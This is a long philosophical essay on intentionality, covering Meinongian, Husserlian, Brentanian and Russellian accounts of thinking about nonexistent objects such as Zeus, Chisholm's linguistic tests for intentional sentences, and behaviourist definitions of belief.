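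According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonexistent Objects* (2006), Hume thought the concept of a nonexistent object contradictory, while Russell's *Principles of Mathematics* (1903) accepted such objects. Two years later Russell had changed his mind. In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) called it "intolerable" that Meinong's objects are apt to break the law of contradiction. For example, the round square would be both round and not round, and "the existent present King of France" would both exist and not exist.

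A follower of Meinong can accept that the round square is both round and square, and fairly reply that this is a contradiction only if no square object is round. Geometry gives us that law for squares that exist, but the Meinongian can say that impossible objects don't obey it.

The other objection is harder to answer. If every list of properties has an object that fits it, then so does the list of Zeus's properties with existence added, which means that a god who throws thunderbolts exists. We could prove the existence of anything in this way. Terence Parsons answered in 1980 by dividing properties into two kinds. "Nuclear" properties, such as having a beard, determine which object we are talking about. Existence is "extranuclear", like being possible or being worshipped, so adding it to the list doesn't give us a new object. This blocks the proof, but Parsons still needs a reason for dividing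 properties in this way other than that it blocks the proof.

Anyone who follows Meinong must also distinguish "there is" from "exists" to be able to say that there is a god who does not exist. Kriegel (2015) observes in *How to Speak of Existence* that many philosophers find that distinction "odious".

### Thinking without a relation

Edmund Husserl gave up the claim that thinking is a relation to its object. On his early view, as Crane summarises it, the object of a thought is never inside the thought. If the object doesn't exist, the thinker is not related to any object, and there is only an act of thinking with a certain "matter", which philosophers would now call its content. Directedness belongs to the structure of the act. The child's act has the same structure, and is directed at Zeus, whether or not Zeus exists.

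Husserl adopted Twardowski's distinction between content and object but thought it far too simple. In *Presentational content*, a section of his *Logical Investigations*, he objects that we can distinguish several things from the object and call them "content".

Husserl doesn't have to posit a Zeus of any kind, inside the mind or outside it. But he then has to say that the content of the child's thought makes it about Zeus rather than Poseidon, since she isn't related to either. This is plausible for one child, but harder to defend when two children think of Zeus in different ways. Suppose one thinks of him as a bearded thrower of thunderbolts, and the other knows only the story in which he becomes a bull and carries off Europa. Their thoughts have little content in common, yet both are about Zeus. Meinong can say that both children are related to the same object. Husserl needs another explanation,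 perhaps that both got the name from the same tradition of stories.

In his 1911 appendix, Brentano similarly doubted that thinking is a relation at all, since its object need not exist, and suggested calling it "quasi-relational". Thinking resembles a relation in how we think about thinkers. If I think of someone who loves flowers, I think of the person directly and of the flowers indirectly. We can't think of the child as thinking of Zeus without also thinking of Zeus, just as we can't think of a house as larger without also thinking of another house. He added that we may speak of nonexistent things as having "being as objects", but only loosely, as we speak of the sun "rising".

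Crane fairly complains that the term "quasi-relation" does little more than draw attention to what needs explaining. Interpreters have usually filled the gap with an adverbial theory, although Taieb notes that Brentano never explicitly put his view that way. When someone walks slowly, "slowly" describes how she walks, not a thing she is related to. Likewise, on the adverbial theory, the child thinks "Zeus-ly", and "Zeus" describes how she thinks. This removes the need for an object, but it makes some simple inferences hard to explain. If the child is thinking of an angry Zeus, it follows that she is thinking of Zeus. But it is not clear why thinking "angry-Zeus-ly" should involve thinking "Zeus-ly", unless the long adverb has parts that work much as an adjective and a noun do.

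In 1915 and 1916, shortly before his death, Brentano seems to have given up his 1911 view and returned to treating thinking as a relation, but one that can hold when one of its terms doesn't exist. Taieb finds this contradictory and prefers the 1911 view.

He thinks the more valuable idea is one Brentano applied to Jupiter, Zeus's Roman counterpart, in a 1908 manuscript. Brentano wrote that if Jupiter were real, a kind of correspondence would hold between him and the person thinking of him, but that this correspondence would not be what makes the thought a thought of Jupiter. So a thought is directed at its object in the same way whether or not the object exists. If the object does exist, the thinker also has a genuine relation to it. This explains why the child can't discover whether Zeus exists by examining her own thought.

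### Russell's analysis of descriptions

Russell had a different way of doing without Zeus. He held that the child's thought is not really about Zeus, although the sentence she would use to express it contains his name. Most ordinary names, on his view, are abbreviated descriptions. Let "Zeus" be short for "the god who rules Olympus", and write $Fx$ for "$x$ is a god who rules Olympus" and $Bx$ for "$x$ is bald". "Zeus is bald" then becomes:

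$$\exists x\,[Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x) \land Bx]$$

In words, some god rules Olympus, no other god does, and he is bald. No part of this sentence stands for Zeus, so the child can understand it even though there is no such god. The sentence is also false, because no god rules Olympus.

One might expect "Zeus is not bald" to be true in that case, but this sentence can mean two things:

$$\neg\exists x\,[Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x) \land Bx]$$

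$$\exists x\,[Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x) \land \neg Bx]$$

The upper formula negates the whole claim that there is exactly one god who rules Olympus and that he is bald. It is true because no god rules Olympus. The lower formula is false because it requires a ruler of Olympus who isn't bald. Russell used this distinction for the King of France, whom we would not find on a list of bald things or on a list of things that aren't bald.

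The analysis also works very well for denials of existence. "Zeus does not exist" means that it is not the case that exactly one god rules Olympus:

$$\neg\exists x\,[Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x)]$$

This is true, and its truth doesn't require a mental or nonexistent object for the speaker to reject. Beliefs are no harder to explain. "The child believes that Zeus is angry" can be true because the child may believe that exactly one god rules Olympus and that he is angry.

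Russell's theory goes wrong with worship. "Zeus is worshipped" has the same form as "Zeus is bald", so we only need to replace $Bx$ with $Wx$:

$$\exists x\,[Fx \land \forall y\,(Fy \to y = x) \land Wx]$$

On Russell's theory, the sentence "The ancient Greeks worshipped Zeus" is false because Zeus does not exist, yet it seems plainly true. This is a more serious problem if *Why “On Denoting”?* is right that ordinary talk about nonexistent things was the main problem Russell's theory had to solve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Frege's view does no better, since on that view a sentence with a name that refers to nothing is neither true nor false. Neither view allows "The child is thinking of Zeus" to be true, and that was the fact we wanted to explain.

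Russell's theory has trouble with "worships" and "thinks of" because only a name follows them, whereas "believes that" is followed by a whole clause, in which he can put his formula. A defender of Russell can look for a hidden clause, and might say that the Greeks worshipped Zeus in that they believed that exactly one god ruled Olympus and sacrificed oxen in the hope of pleasing him. That could be true even if Zeus did not exist. But fearing Zeus, admiring him and simply thinking of him would each need its own paraphrase, and Russell's theory provides no rule for finding them.

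Russell's view of names has also lost support since the 1970s. People often use a name successfully without knowing any description that fits only its bearer. A child who knows only that Zeus is a Greek god can wonder what he looked like, though that description also fits Hermes. Another objection, from Saul Kripke, is that if "Cicero" meant "the Roman orator who denounced Catiline", then Cicero could not have failed to denounce Catiline, but clearly he might not have done so.

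### Zalta, Crane and what still divides them

Gilbert Ryle declared Meinong's theory "dead, buried and not going to be resurrected". Mari and Paolini Paoletti (2013), in *Meinong Strikes Again*, count this among philosophers' bad prophecies. Reicher (2025), in *Meinongianism*, discusses the many modern reconstructions of the theory at book length.

Edward Zalta developed one of them from a suggestion by Meinong's student Ernst Mally. On Zalta's view, Zeus is an abstract object, and he exists. Abstract objects can have properties in two ways, by *encoding* them or by *exemplifying* them. Zeus encodes being a god and throwing thunderbolts, which means that these properties define which abstract object he is. He doesn't exemplify them, though a real god would. He does exemplify being worshipped by the Greeks, so "The Greeks worshipped Zeus" is true, and it follows that they worshipped something.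 When we say that Zeus does not exist, we mean that nothing exemplifies the properties he encodes. The round square causes no contradiction, because it encodes being round and being square without exemplifying them.

Zalta can therefore keep the claims that thinking is a relation and that relations need both terms, but strictly speaking he gives up the claim that people think of things that do not exist. One might object, as with Brentano's mental objects, that the child is thinking of a god, not an abstract object. Zalta's position is better than Brentano's because Zalta's Zeus isn't part of anyone's mind, and both children can think of him. But one has to accept that "Zeus is a god" uses "is" in a special sense. Many philosophers also hesitate to add abstract objects because they understand the natural sciences to show a world of only concrete things in space and time.

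Tim Crane, on the other side, concludes from Brentano's change of mind that once we stop locating objects in the mind, there is "no real place for an intentional relation at all". In a 2013 book, described briefly in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes properties that depend on representation from substantial ones. Being worshipped depends on how people represent things, so it can be true of Zeus even though Zeus does not exist. Being bald is substantial, and only something that exists can be bald. Crane can therefore count "Zeus is worshipped" as true and "Zeus is bald" as false, which Russell couldn't.

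Crane also accepts that there is something the Greeks worshipped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nonexistent Objects*, he holds that phrases such as "there is something" carry no commitment to existence. Readers who take "there is something" to mean "something exists" will think that Crane has reintroduced Meinong's objects while denying that he is committed to them. He can answer that facts about the Greeks' beliefs and sacrifices are enough to make it true that there is something they worshipped.

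Zalta and Crane agree that the Greeks worshipped Zeus, that they worshipped something, and that Zeus, in the ordinary sense, does not exist. They disagree about what makes the first two claims true. Zalta thinks an abstract object is required, while Crane thinks the worshippers are enough. Their disagreement depends in part on what "exists" means, and there is no settled account of that. Kriegel recommends Brentano's late proposal that to say something exists is to say that believing in it is the correct attitude. "Zeus does not exist" would then mean that we ought to disbelieve in Zeus. This avoids treating existence as a property that Zeus lacks, but disbelieving in Zeus is still a state directed at Zeus, so the proposal does not explain how a thought can be about something that does not exist.

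Philosophers disagree about how much a child's thought of Zeus has in common with her thought of her brother. Some hold that when we think about a particular person, we couldn't have that same thought if the person didn't exist. If they are right, her two thoughts differ in kind, even if she believes in both Zeus and her brother and notices no difference. Husserl would say that both thoughts are directed in the same way and that her brother happens to exist. His view better explains why she can't tell the difference by reflection, but the first view better explains why her thought is about her own brother and not some other boy who fits everything she believes about him.

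## Chisholm's three tests for sentences about belief

Chisholm thought that Brentano's doctrine had never needed a special type of nonexistent object, only a type of psychological phenomenon unlike anything physical. He looked for the difference between the psychological and the physical in the sentences we use to report what people believe and want. This let him build on agreements about what sentences imply, which people can usually reach by talking it over even if they disagree about what a belief is. For example, philosophers who disagree about whether a child can be related to Zeus can still agree that "The child is thinking of Zeus" may be true although there is no Zeus.

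Chisholm also needed the thesis for his own project. In the preface to *Perceiving*, Chisholm (1957) traced many puzzles about perception to our failure to understand how the words we use for it are related. He then explained some of these words in terms of others. Roughly, you perceive something to be a tiger when it is a tiger, it appears to you in some way, and you take it to be a tiger on adequate evidence. Taking it to be a tiger amounts to assuming that it is one. Chisholm could take the analysis no further, so in the last chapter he asked whether Brentano's thesis is true of assuming.

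According to Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, Chisholm wanted to put Brentano's doctrine in a form that would make sense to linguistic philosophers, whose approach dominated the English-speaking world after the Second World War.

### From one test to three

Chisholm started with a single test. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs* (1952), he counts a simple statement as intentional if it uses a name or description without implying either that there is or that there isn't anything to which the expression applies. "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" passes because it leaves open whether there is a Grail, but "The horse eats his oats" fails because there must be oats for him to eat. Chisholm spells "intentional" with a t, although he is describing sentences and not minds.

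Chisholm knew that many sentences that have nothing to do with minds pass the test. "The roof is vulnerable to future hurricanes" passes, since there may be no future hurricanes. So does "This lizard is smaller than a dragon". His list of awkward cases also includes claims about the purpose of an acorn, claims that something is possible or probable, and "Virtue ought to be rewarded in Heaven". He could paraphrase some of these. The first, for example, becomes the claim that the roof would be damaged if there were hurricanes, which is not intentional. For possibility, probability and ethics he said only that there were "various plausible analyses", and left open whether they were adequate.

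Denials cause further trouble for the 1952 test. "James did not shoot a tiger" leaves open whether there are any tigers, so it passes the test unless the word "simple" excludes negative sentences. The same is true of almost any sentence denying that someone did something physical to an object.

By 1956, when Chisholm published *Sentences About Believing*, the one test had become three. Critics usually quote his wording from *Perceiving*, published a year later. He does not name the tests, but we can call them the existence test, the clause test and the substitution test. Two of them mention the contradictory of a sentence, which is true exactly when the sentence is false.

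The existence test is for simple sentences that use a name or description. A sentence passes if neither it nor its contradictory implies either that the name or description applies to something or that it applies to nothing. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" passes, because there may or may not be honest men, whether or not he looked for one.

The clause test is for noncompound sentences that contain a further clause. Let $S$ be the whole sentence and $p$ the clause. $S$ passes if it meets four conditions, where the struck-through arrow means "does not imply":

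$$S \nRightarrow p,\qquad S \nRightarrow \neg p,\qquad \neg S \nRightarrow p,\qquad \neg S \nRightarrow \neg p$$

"James believes there are tigers in India" passes. "He succeeded in visiting India" fails, because it implies that he visited India.

The substitution test applies to a sentence $A$ that contains one of two names or descriptions of the same thing. Let $E$ be the identity statement linking the two, and let $B$ be the result of replacing that name or description in $A$ with the other. $A$ passes if $A$ and $E$ together do not imply $B$. In Chisholm's example, most of us knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was the one in command ($A$), and Eisenhower was the man who was to succeed Truman ($E$). But it is false that most of us knew in 1944 that the man who was to succeed Truman was the one in command ($B$).

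Chisholm says that the substitution test is essentially Frege's idea of indirect reference. He needed the test for verbs such as "know" and "see", because what someone knows must be true, so a report of knowledge can't pass the clause test. A sentence counts as intentional if it passes any one of the three tests.

### The contradictory and the compound rule

"He is able to visit India" shows why the tests mention the contradictory. The sentence doesn't imply that he will visit India or that he won't. But "He is not able to visit India" implies that he will not visit India, so the original sentence fails the clause test. The same requirement excludes "James did not shoot a tiger", since its contradictory implies that there was a tiger.

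This protection depends on grammar, though. "He is capable of making a visit to India" means much the same as "He is able to visit India", but it contains the description "a visit to India", so the existence test applies. The reworded sentence passes because neither it nor its contradictory implies that there are visits to India or that there aren't, since other people may or may not go. Chisholm treats "This weapon, suitably placed, is capable of causing the destruction of Boston" as intentional, apparently because "the destruction of Boston" is a description of this kind.

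A compound sentence, which joins two or more sentences with words such as "and", "or", "if" or "because", is intentional if and only if at least one of its components is. "If Parsifal sought the Holy Grail, he was a Christian" is intentional because "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" is. Without this separate rule, "There are tigers in India if and only if there is jungle there" would pass the clause test, because neither it nor its contradictory settles whether there are tigers in India. Under the rule it is not intentional, because its components are only about tigers and jungle.

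Ciecierski (2016), in *Linguistic Criteria of Intentionality*, objects that the rule, without any argument, counts "Grass is green or John thinks that 2 + 2 = 5" as intentional. He adds that "Neither John believes that, nor Barbra does" also counts, though it attributes no belief to anyone. This second result seems harmless, because we use the concept of belief even to deny that people believe something, and Chisholm wants to know whether we could do without sentences that use that concept.

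Ciecierski's other example is "John thinks that he will visit New York rather than Chicago", which he reads as a compound with two ordinary components and no intentional one. Chisholm could reply that "rather than" is part of what John thinks. On that reading, the sentence is noncompound and passes the clause test.

### Eight sentences

The table below applies the existence test when a noun follows the verb and the clause test when a clause follows it. It treats "visit India" as short for a clause. A dash means the test does not apply.

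| Sentence | Existence test | Clause test | Substitution test | Describes a mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diogenes looked for an honest man. | passes | – | passes | yes |
| Diogenes sits in his tub. | fails | – | fails | no |
| James believes there are tigers in India. | – | passes | passes | yes |
| Most of us knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was the one in command. | – | fails | passes | yes |
| James sees a tiger. | fails | – | fails | yes |
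| He is able to visit India. | – | fails | fails | no |
| It is probable that it will rain. | – | passes | – | no |
| It is necessary that eight is greater than seven. | – | fails | passes | no |

The sentence about necessity adapts an example of Quine's. Eight is the number of planets, and eight is necessarily greater than seven. But there could have been only six planets, so it isn't necessary that the number of planets is greater than seven.

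The tests sort five of the eight sentences correctly. They miss "James sees a tiger", which is intentional, and they wrongly count the sentences about probability and necessity as intentional.

### Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis

These three errors would be fatal if Chisholm had claimed that a sentence is about a mind exactly when it passes. Sanford (1997), in *Chisholm on Brentano's thesis*, finds two claims in Chisholm's writings. One is that all psychological sentences, and no others, are intentional. The other is that no intentional sentence about psychology is equivalent to a nonintentional one. Sanford thinks the claim about equivalence is the more plausible and interesting of the two, and it is closer to the thesis in *Perceiving*, which concerns what we need to say. That thesis has two parts:

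1. We do not need intentional sentences to describe what is not psychological.
2. To describe believing, perceiving, wanting and other such attitudes, we must either (a) use intentional sentences or (b) use terms that we do not need for describing anything nonpsychological.

The first part allows us to use intentional sentences about physical things if we can replace them with nonintentional ones. Chisholm replaces the sentence about the weapon with "If this weapon were suitably placed, then Boston would be destroyed." His other example is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12." This passes the substitution test, because twelve is the number of the apostles and nobody would say that the register knows anything about apostles. But we can instead say that if you press the keys marked "7" and "5", the register will yield a slip marked "12".

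The paraphrase mentions only marks on keys and paper, not numbers. It is still adequate, because a shopkeeper who says that the register knows its sums means only that it produces the right marks. "The child knows that 7 and 5 are 12" seems to mean more than that she produces the right marks. Whether any description of her behaviour could replace that sentence is a question about behavioural definitions.

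Clause (b) is needed because we could avoid saying that a man takes something to be a deer by saying that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive", which passes none of the tests. In 1952 Chisholm discussed similar invented expressions, including Russell's "I am cat-perceptive" and a psychologist's "The dog has an F-expectancy". He pointed out that the psychologist can probably explain "F-expectancy" only by telling us that the dog expects food. In 1957 he dealt with such terms by observing that we don't need them outside psychology.

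Clause (b) would be too weak by itself. Botanists use the term "photosynthesis", which nobody needs for describing rocks, but this doesn't make plants psychological. Chisholm has to answer that we can explain "photosynthesis" in the language of chemistry, whereas nobody can explain "deer-inclusive" in nonintentional language without such technical terms. He does say that the invented sentence supports his thesis unless somebody can re-express it in that way. His thesis therefore depends mostly on the claim that certain sentences can't be translated into nonintentional language, and the tests only identify which sentences would need translating.

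### Seeing a tiger

"James sees a tiger" implies that there is a tiger. If the tiger is the animal that killed the goat, it also follows that James sees the animal that killed the goat. Place notes that "watch", "look at" and "listen to" work the same way, and that they are not intentional by any proposed test. Niel (2020), in *Intentionality and the Logico-Linguistic Commitment*, takes this as evidence that the whole approach is mistaken. Perception is a standard case of a directed mental state, yet it fails the existence and clause tests, and Niel thinks the substitution test is an artificial way to classify it as intentional.

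Chisholm's substitution test covers reports of seeing *that* something is so. Someone may see that John is the man in the corner, and John may be ill, but it doesn't follow that the person sees that John is ill. Chisholm also holds that every such report entails a report about what the person takes to be the case. These reports pass the clause test. For example, "He takes those rocks to be the reef" leaves open whether they are the reef.

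One could extend this reply to plain watching. A man watching a tiger may take it for a log, but he presumably takes it for something. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that perception is intentional only because the perceiver takes things to be a certain way. A critic such as Niel will answer that the man's seeing was already directed at the tiger, whatever the man took it to be.

### Comparison, probability and laws

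In a footnote, Chisholm admits that "Some lizards look like dragons" may be an exception. He adds the words "other than those describing relations of comparison" to the first part of his thesis and says that this affects nothing else. The addition may not be necessary. Donald Williams had suggested that we can say "The Holy Grail is a goblet" without implying that there is a Grail, and Chisholm paraphrased this as "If there were a Holy Grail, it would be a goblet." We can paraphrase the claim that a lizard is smaller than a dragon in the same way, since any dragon would be larger than the lizard.

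"It is probable that it will rain" is more troublesome, because its contradictory doesn't rule out rain. One reply is that "probable" refers to people's evidence, so the sentence is covertly about what they have reason to believe. Another is that the sentence means that rain usually follows weather of this sort, a claim about frequencies that passes none of the tests. A physicist who says that an atom will probably decay within the hour doesn't seem to be talking about anyone's evidence. Frequencies suit this case better, because most atoms of that kind do decay within an hour. But no single analysis obviously covers both sentences, and Chisholm doesn't choose one.

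Sentences about laws of nature pass the substitution test. Suppose copper is Ava's favourite metal. It is a law that copper conducts electricity, but it isn't a law that Ava's favourite metal does. Chisholm could replace "It is a law that copper conducts electricity" with "If anything were copper, it would conduct electricity", as he did with the weapon.

Such "would" sentences are themselves logically peculiar. Suppose it is true that if Stevenson had won the 1952 election, Eisenhower would have stayed out of the White House. Eisenhower did win, but on the natural reading it is false that if Stevenson had won, the winner would have stayed out of the White House. The "would" sentence avoids counting as intentional under the substitution test only because it is compound and neither half is intentional. The compound rule is therefore important to Chisholm's thesis, because without it he would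 be replacing one sort of intentional sentence about physical things with another.

### Belief and necessity

Necessity is the most instructive of the counterexamples because "necessarily" and "James believes that" are grammatically alike. Each goes in front of a whole sentence, and each can stop us from swapping one name for another name of the same thing. One reply is that the necessity sentence has a second reading. We can say *of* the number of planets, which is eight, that it could not have been less than seven, and then the swap keeps the sentence true. But belief reports have a similar reading, so this reply doesn't separate belief from necessity. We can say *of* New York that Justin believes it to be bigger than Toronto, and then any name for New York will do.

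In "Notes on the Logic of Believing" (1963), Chisholm tried to distinguish belief from necessity by their logic. The approach is promising because the two permit different inferences. If it is necessary that every square has four sides, then whatever follows from this is also necessary. But James may believe the axioms of geometry without believing a theorem that follows from them. The two also differ in what follows from a generalization. On the usual logic of necessity, if it is necessary that everything has a certain property, then each thing has it necessarily. But James may believe that everything is made of matter without having any belief about a particular moon of Saturn that he has never heard of.

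Necessity also differs from belief in that some claims about what is necessary are logical truths. "It is necessary that eight is greater than seven" could not have been false, but "James believes that eight is greater than seven" could have been, even though what he believes could not. One might therefore propose that a phrase is intentional if putting it before a sentence always gives a claim that could be true and could be false, even when the sentence is one of arithmetic. "It is necessary that" would fail this test, and "It is probable that" might too, if arithmetic is certain to be true.

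These differences show that belief is not a kind of necessity, but not that only mental states have the logic of belief. "This page states that eight is greater than seven" could also be true or false, though a page has no mind. Chisholm would say that the page states something only because people use its marks to do so, which is a claim about where meaning comes from rather than about the form of the sentence.

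Chisholm kept revising his definitions. Ciecierski quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who attended Chisholm's seminars at Brown University in the early 1960s. Each week Chisholm presented an improved definition of "intentional sentence" and challenged the others to refute it. Kim believed they mostly succeeded. Chisholm often repaired the definition at the blackboard, and when he didn't, he brought a new one the next week. Niel reports that in 1966 Chisholm still described his aim as contrasting intentional concepts with "other modal concepts". The dissertation *Chisholm on Intentionality* concludes that none of his criteria was adequate, and that without an adequate criterion, his linguistic version of Brentano's thesis is much weaker.

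### Negations and necessary truths

Some of Chisholm's definitions allow a sentence to be intentional when its negation is not. Sanford thinks that this ruins any defence of the claim about equivalence. Under the 1952 test, for example, "James does not see a tiger" is intentional, but "James sees a tiger" is not. Someone can therefore report that James does not see a tiger by stating the nonintentional sentence and adding that it is false. This is hardly a translation of psychology into physics, but a test that draws the line this way gives us no reason to deny that it is one.

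The clauses about contradictories fix this fault in the existence and clause tests, but not in the substitution test, which has no such clause. "It is necessary that eight is greater than seven" passes the substitution test. Its negation fails because it cannot be true, and a sentence that cannot be true implies every sentence, including the one with the names swapped.

Sanford's repair uses the idea of logical independence. Two sentences are independent if either can be true or false whatever the truth value of the other. The four conditions of the clause test hold exactly when $S$ and $p$ are independent. The substitution test involves three sentences, so Sanford extends the idea to mutual independence among any number of sentences. The revised criteria remove the asymmetry, since a sentence passes them exactly when its negation does. They would still admit "It is probable that it will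 rain", which is independent of whether it rains.

Belief in necessary truths also poses a problem for the clause test. "John believes that 2 + 3 = 5" strictly fails the test, because every sentence implies that 2 + 3 = 5. Ciecierski proposes that if one sentence passes, every sentence of the same form should count as intentional. The sentence about John would then count because the one about James's belief about tigers does. The proposal is sensible, but it applies the label to verbs such as "believes" rather than to particular sentences.

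### Glass that is liable to break

Solubility and brittleness are dispositions, or tendencies to do something if the occasion arises. In 1986 C. B. Martin and K. Pfeifer argued that physical dispositions pass all the usual tests of intentionality. In one of their examples, a machine is capable of affecting the clouds so that it will rain tomorrow. Neither this claim nor its contradictory implies that it will rain tomorrow or that it won't, since rain may come without the machine. The example avoids the objection that excluded "He is able to visit India".

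Place found many of their examples contrived and used one pair throughout: "Joe wants to eat an apple" and "The pane of glass is liable to break". The glass does well on the tests of directedness. It may never break, but we can describe its condition only by mentioning breaking. That condition is also indefinite in a way that Elizabeth Anscombe had noticed in intentions. You may mean to put a book on the table without meaning to put it in any particular spot. Similarly, the glass is liable to break, but not into any particular number of pieces.

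The glass example does badly on the other tests. To apply the clause test, Place had to write "It is liable to be true that the pane of glass breaks", which is very unnatural English. He found no way for the example to pass the substitution test. Martin and Pfeifer's example was an acid that was able to turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object at a certain place. The paper was also the only object of a certain mass there, but they say it does not follow that the acid was able to turn the paper into the only object of that mass there. Place objects that they invented a disposition tied to one occasion, whereas a real disposition always has many possible manifestations.

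Place concludes that directedness is the mark of dispositions, whether mental or physical. He thinks substitution fails for a different reason. In his view, the sentence "Philip believes that Tully denounced Catiline" reports what Philip would say if asked, so replacing "Tully" with "Cicero" might misquote Philip even though the two names refer to the same man.

Place supports this with a point from Donald Davidson. If Joe is a dog who is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man, we may say that Joe is pleased that the Bishop has returned, because a dog has no words for us to misquote. We may not say this of a man called Joe who doesn't know that Victor is a bishop.

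Both conclusions go too far. The glass is directed at breaking, which is the manifestation of its disposition. Ava's belief that Hesperus is shining is about a planet, but the belief's manifestations are things she does, such as pointing at the sky or saying that Hesperus is shining. The difference is hard to see in Place's example of wanting an apple, because eating the apple is both what Joe wants and what his desire leads him to do. Beliefs about the past, or about Zeus, are not about the actions they lead to.

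Quotation may explain why we are so careful about names when we report what people believe, but it doesn't explain the following case. Suppose a dog growls at a man in a mask who is its owner. The dog is afraid of the man in the mask, but saying that it is afraid of its owner would be misleading and would lead us to predict its behaviour badly. The dog has no words, so the difference must lie in how the man appears to it.

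### From reports to states

A feature of a report can come from at least three places: the state reported, the words the believer would use, or the logic of the sentence that reports it. Swapping names can fail in sentences about necessity, which don't involve anyone's way of thinking, so a failed swap is never enough to show that a sentence is about a mind. The example of James and his tiger shows that a sentence can be about a mind even when the swap succeeds. The tests are better evidence when we already know that a sentence is about a believer. They then show that a list of the things she has beliefs about would not tell us what she believes.

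Even a perfect test would not settle what belief is, because we could replace "believes" with invented terms that pass none of the tests without changing anyone's mental state. The important question is whether physical language could convey the same information. Sanford notes, in a passage quoted by Ontology.co, that Chisholm did not think a negative answer would show that there is "a ghost in the machine". Sanford agrees that the thesis does not imply dualism, the doctrine that mind and body are distinct, but he thinks it does seem to imply that the concepts of intentional psychology are independent of those of physics. Concepts can be independent in this way even if every believer is a physical thing.

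Chisholm later changed the order of explanation. According to Niel, by 1981 he held that the intentional has primacy over the linguistic, so we should explain what words mean by what people think. In *The Primacy of the Intentional* he also questioned the assumption that believing and desiring are primarily attitudes to propositions. That assumption had made the clause test look natural.

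## Whether belief can be defined in terms of behaviour

Chisholm replaced the claim that a cash register "knows" its sums with a description of what it prints when someone presses the keys. In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers and psychologists hoped to replace claims about what people believe with descriptions of behaviour in the same way. Behaviourists wanted to explain what people and animals do in terms of stimuli and responses. If "James believes there are tigers in India" were shorthand for a complicated fact about what James does or would do, Chisholm's version of Brentano's thesis would be false.

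To refute Chisholm, a definition of belief must avoid both intentional words and terms invented for psychology. This excludes some words that sound behaviouristic, such as "ready for", which Chisholm points out is intentional. A householder can be ready for a burglar who never comes. In *Perceiving* he tested the most promising definitions he could find.

### Belief as a readiness to use words

The usual way to find out what someone believes is to ask. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer built on this in his inaugural lecture, *Thinking and Meaning*. He proposed that a man is thinking of a unicorn if, among other things, he is disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns, and that he believes there are unicorns if, among other things, he is disposed to utter sentences containing words that refer to them.

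The word "designate" is a problem for Ayer because it is itself intentional. Neither "In German, 'Einhorn' designates unicorns" nor its denial settles whether there are unicorns, so the sentence passes Chisholm's existence test. The noise "Einhorn" is physical, but it designates unicorns only because German speakers use it that way. Chisholm quotes John Hospers, who compares a sentence's derived meaning to moonlight, whose source is the sun. Ayer therefore needs a definition of "designates" that doesn't mention what speakers think.

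The logician Rudolf Carnap had offered something close to this in 1955. He defined what a word means to a speaker as the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. He didn't define "apply", so Chisholm supplied a definition for him, by which a speaker applies a word to a thing if he says yes when someone asks him the word as a question in the thing's presence. We could then discover what "Hund" means to Karl, a German speaker, by showing him various things and asking "Hund?" each time.

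Suppose Karl sees a fox and mistakes it for a dog. When asked "Hund?", he says yes, so the fox meets the definition's condition for his word "Hund". But Karl means *dog* by "Hund", as other Germans do, and the definition wrongly treats his mistake about the animal as part of what he means by the word.

Counting only the things to which Karl would apply a word more often than not works for dogs, which he usually identifies correctly, but it gives the wrong result if he has met only one fox and took it for a dog. He wasn't willing to call it "Fuchs", so the fox doesn't meet the condition for "Fuchs", even if he knows what the word means. A worse case arises if Karl believes in unicorns and the only time he thinks he sees one, he is looking at a horse. The horse then meets the condition for "Einhorn".

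One might instead ask what Karl *would* say if we showed him many foxes at close range in good light. This helps with foxes, but we would have to exclude every situation in which Karl would be fooled, and it is hard to say what those situations have in common except that he would be fooled. It doesn't help with unicorns, because we have none to show him.

The obvious repair is to say that Karl applies "Hund" to whatever he *believes* to be a dog. This is true, but it makes the account circular, because Ayer wanted to explain belief by the meanings of words and this explains the meanings of words by belief. Carnap conceded, in a reply to Chisholm, that "designates" should be defined in terms of "believes".

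### The bell and the dog's food

A dog can expect food although it has no words, so a behaviourist may do better to begin with signs. A dog that has often heard a bell before its meals comes to treat the bell as a sign of food. If we could define "sign" without intentional words, we might then say that a man takes something to be a tiger when there is a sign to him that it is one.

On one common view, a sign is a substitute for the thing it signifies. A bell is a sign of food to a dog, on this view, because it affects the dog in a similar way to food. Chisholm asks how similar the effects must be. If the bell needs to have only *some* of the effects of food, everything is a sign of everything else, because any two stimuli have some effect in common, such as activity in the nerves. If it must have *all* the effects of food, it is a sign of food only if the dog tries to eat it, as the philosopher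 Charles Morris noticed. And if it must have effects that *only* food can have, nothing but food can be a sign of food.

We want the bell to have the right effects, neither too many nor too few. In 1953 the psychologist Charles Osgood tried to specify them. On his definition, a sign produces part of the behaviour that the object would produce, and does so because the subject has previously encountered the two together. This resolves some of the difficulties, but Chisholm objected that he had never seen the President of the United States, so on Osgood's definition no announcement could signify to him that the President was about to arrive.

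The philosopher Hans Reichenbach looked for the right effects inside the body. He proposed that a person takes something to be a dog if she is in a bodily state that she is in whenever a dog stimulates her senses. But being alive is one such state, so his proposal implies that she takes something to be a dog whenever she is alive.

Reichenbach replied that for a person to take something to be a dog, her body must have *all* the neural properties that it has to have whenever a dog stimulates her senses. This excludes a person who is merely alive. But it also implies that whenever a dog stimulates her senses, she takes it to be a dog, so nobody could see a dog and think it was a fox. Chisholm also considers a stricter version, on which she can be in the relevant states only when a dog is stimulating her senses. He says we would then have no way of knowing whether anybody ever takes anything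 to be a dog. It would also be impossible to mistake a fox for a dog, which is the mistake we began with.

### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm thought it more promising to say that a sign prepares the subject for the thing signified. The bell only has to change how the dog will react when the food comes or fails to come; it needn't make the dog behave as though food were already there. Chisholm borrowed Husserl's words "fulfil" and "disrupt" for these reactions. Russell had written of a "yes-feeling" when things go as we expect, and of surprise when they don't. Perhaps physiologists could describe both without mentioning expectation.

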